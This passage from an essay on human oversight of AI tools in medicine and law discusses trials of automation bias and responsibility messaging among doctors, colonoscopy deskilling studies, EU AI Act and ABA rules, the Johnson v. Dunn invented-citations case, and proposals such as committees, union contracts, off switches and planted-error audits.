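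*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of nudges meant to make doctors check AI suggestions. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, a traffic light and numerical rating based on the average of three language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the suggestions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

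The doctors benefited from these cues without helping to design them. But other models can probably recognise a planted error quite easily, whereas in practice several models may make the same mistake. A green light would then wrongly reassure the doctor.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liability should also give professionals a reason to look. In July 2026 Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, reported a randomised trial of this idea, registered as ISRCTN16943519. They assigned 105 licensed doctors on a Chinese online platform to four groups and analysed the results of 96, after excluding nine who had failed attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases and then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the AI disagreed, the doctor could revise the diagnosis. Every group used the same AI, and only the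 messages about responsibility differed:

- the control group received no such message;
- the full responsibility group read that the doctor was solely responsible;
- the equal responsibility group read that doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally;
- the dynamic responsibility group received reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
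|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, but its larger confidence gap could not. If that gap was overconfidence, its doctors were about 88% confident on average and right half the time.

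Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other groups, with no significant difference between these two groups. The dynamic group was 22 points more accurate than the equal group, so its doctors were apparently much better at choosing which advice to take. But Liu and Wu did not plant wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors each group caught.

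Sole responsibility made no difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that blame alone makes people careful. But these doctors only read a message on a screen, and nobody could sue them. The groups were also small, with 24 doctors in each. Liu and Wu say they used simple randomisation, which would produce equal groups only about one time in 900, so the platform may have recruited until every group was full. They filed their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards.

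The reminders also could not catch a mistake that the doctor and the AI had both made, because the software went straight to the next case when the two agreed.

### Skill after routine use of AI

Professionals can catch an AI's mistake only if they could have found the right answer without it, and they may lose that ability through lack of practice. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Late in 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, but switched it on only on certain days. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies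 done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This observational study compared two periods, and more than the software changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which a busier clinic might well have reduced.

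Results with AI add to this doubt. When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before its introduction. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%. Detection therefore seems to have fallen whether or not doctors used AI. Doctors may have lost skills they need with or without AI, or the patients and the workload may have changed.

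*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.70 in Poland. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but kept no clear advantage afterwards. They were gaining experience over about two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

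The studies used different measures and tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss may be temporary. If so, regular days without AI wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since the Polish doctors already had them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so it is too early to treat the loss as established.

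Neither study was about codesign. Doctors who helped design the software would need practice as much as anyone else, but they could ask for features that provide it, such as hiding the AI's marks until they have looked on their own.

### What the rules require

Most professional and legal rules require supervision of AI tools and leave their design to others. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, protect confidential information and check the output as far as the tool and the task require. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to read every contract it later summarises. Managers must set clear policies, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them. The opinion does not require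 firms to consult the lawyers who will use a tool. It is advisory, since each state enforces its own rules.

The EU's AI Act covers more of what professionals need. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that developers of high-risk systems must provide the means of oversight, and organisations that use them must assign people to carry it out. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of those organisations' duties, requires these people to have competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. Organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents.

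Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to consult them. This duty covers workers who will be "subject to" the system, which may not include a nurse who receives alerts about patients. National law can give staff more power. In Germany, for instance, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

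None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and the law firm Cooley gives medical devices as an example. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also relaxed a duty already in force, so organisations using AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring it.

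The Act could discourage codesign. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, so a hospital may let its nurses adjust only what the vendor allows.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health care and technology organisations. It recommends formal governance of AI, local testing, monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. Clinicians would take part in that governance, which comes closer to consulting them than anything in the other two sets of rules. But the guidance doesn't oblige hospitals to consult the staff who will use a particular tool, and it gives them no vote.

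### A policy that did not stop invented citations

In Johnson v. Dunn, a federal case in Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow filed invented citations even though it had warned its lawyers about AI and restricted its use. The firm was defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of its lawyers used ChatGPT to find supporting cases and added the citations to two motions that a colleague had drafted. Nobody at the firm checked them, and the other side discovered that they were false. The lawyer who used ChatGPT admitted breaking the firm's rules.

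In July 2025 the judge, Anna Manasco, publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They were the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, the colleague who had drafted the motions, and the head of their practice group. She also made them give copies of the decision to their clients, and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other cases. She did not sanction two other lawyers or the firm. In her view, the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct.

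The lawyers had the skill to check a citation, the authority to remove it and easy access to legal databases. Their colleagues probably saw no reason to check the citations, because they came from another experienced lawyer. Under the policy, people were supposed to check citations, but no step would reveal when they hadn't. Software that looked up every citation before filing would have caught the invented cases, no matter who designed it.

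Codesign could have helped mainly by giving lawyers an approved tool that they preferred to ChatGPT, because helping to design the firm's own software does not prevent errors in other products that lawyers use.

The decision fairly blamed the people who could most easily have prevented the error. It also means a firm may avoid sanctions by having a reasonable policy, even if the policy fails. That gives firms less reason to find out whether their lawyers check for errors.

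### Committees, contracts and the power to switch off

Someone has to keep looking for errors after the design workshop ends and the tool is launched. A standing committee like the one for Sepsis Watch can compare results across wards and notice patterns that no individual would see, but it can't oversee tools it doesn't know about. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) discusses a survey in which two-thirds of hospital doctors used AI in their clinical work, mostly without a connection to their hospital's own systems.

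Union contracts can cover matters that a design committee doesn't control. The Kaiser mental health contract leaves decisions about AI to management, but a stronger contract could bar a hospital from disciplining a nurse for reasonably overriding an AI tool. It could also bar the hospital from cutting staff when it introduces a tool, so that some of the time saved goes to checking the tool's output. Such clauses would give nurses the authority to override the tool and the time to check it, even if they had no say in the software.

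Incident reports show committees what kinds of mistake a tool makes. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls for ways to report errors such as missed polyps without adding much to doctors' work. Reports can't show how many errors there are, because nobody reports a polyp that both the doctor and the software missed. Hospitals could also collect clinicians' reasons for overriding a tool, though requiring reasons made little difference to adherence in head-to-head trials. Requiring them adds work only for clinicians who reject advice, when accepting it too quickly may be the bigger problem.

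The power to switch a tool off is more useful if staff have agreed in advance when to use it. Suppose 20% of a tool's alerts are normally correct, and a committee lets the nurse in charge pause the alerts if no more than three of the last 40 were correct. In any set of 40 alerts, this rule would pause a tool that was working normally about 3% of the time. If the share of correct alerts had dropped to 5%, it would pause the tool 86% of the time. Nurses could help choose these numbers, since they know how disruptive false alarms are. The rule wouldn't detect a tool that had stopped raising alerts about patients who needed them. Detecting that would require a separate check of patients without alerts.

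No published trial appears to have measured whether a committee, a contract, a reporting system or an off switch increases the share of AI errors that professionals catch. The Kenyan clinical officers who used AI Consult were free to reject its advice, but most of their responses to red alerts were unjustified, so the authority to reject advice is not enough to ensure that professionals respond to it well.

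Hospitals and law firms could plant errors in AI output to measure how many their staff catch. Airport security already tests screeners this way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. A law firm could put false citations into AI drafts and reveal them when a lawyer tried to approve the document. To detect a rise in the share caught from 30% to 45%, the firm would need about 160 planted errors in each group compared, and more if each lawyer saw several. Planted errors would also give people a reason to look for real ones. In hospitals, the software would have to reveal planted errors before anyone could act on them.

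### Blame without control

Critics can object that codesign makes staff answer for a tool they still don't control, much as Green argues that human oversight does. A hospital might ask six nurses to choose an alert threshold, record their agreement in the minutes, and cite it when a patient dies after a missed warning. Those nurses didn't choose the model, the vendor or that night's staffing levels, and the nurse on duty may not have been one of the six. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

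Advocates of codesign can reply that professionals already take the blame without it, as the lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn did. Codesign can at least give them some of the control they lack. A record of who decided what can incriminate professionals, but it can also protect them, for example if the minutes show that nurses asked for a lower threshold and management refused.

The reply works only where participants have real power. Nurses who were only consulted could reasonably refuse to let the hospital record their attendance as approval. Even nurses with a binding vote on the threshold should answer only for that choice, while management remains responsible for staffing and the vendor for the model. The vetoed California bill would have limited attempts to blame workers for not overriding the software. Before agreeing to help design a tool, a nurse without such protection has good reason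 to ask for the power to pause it.
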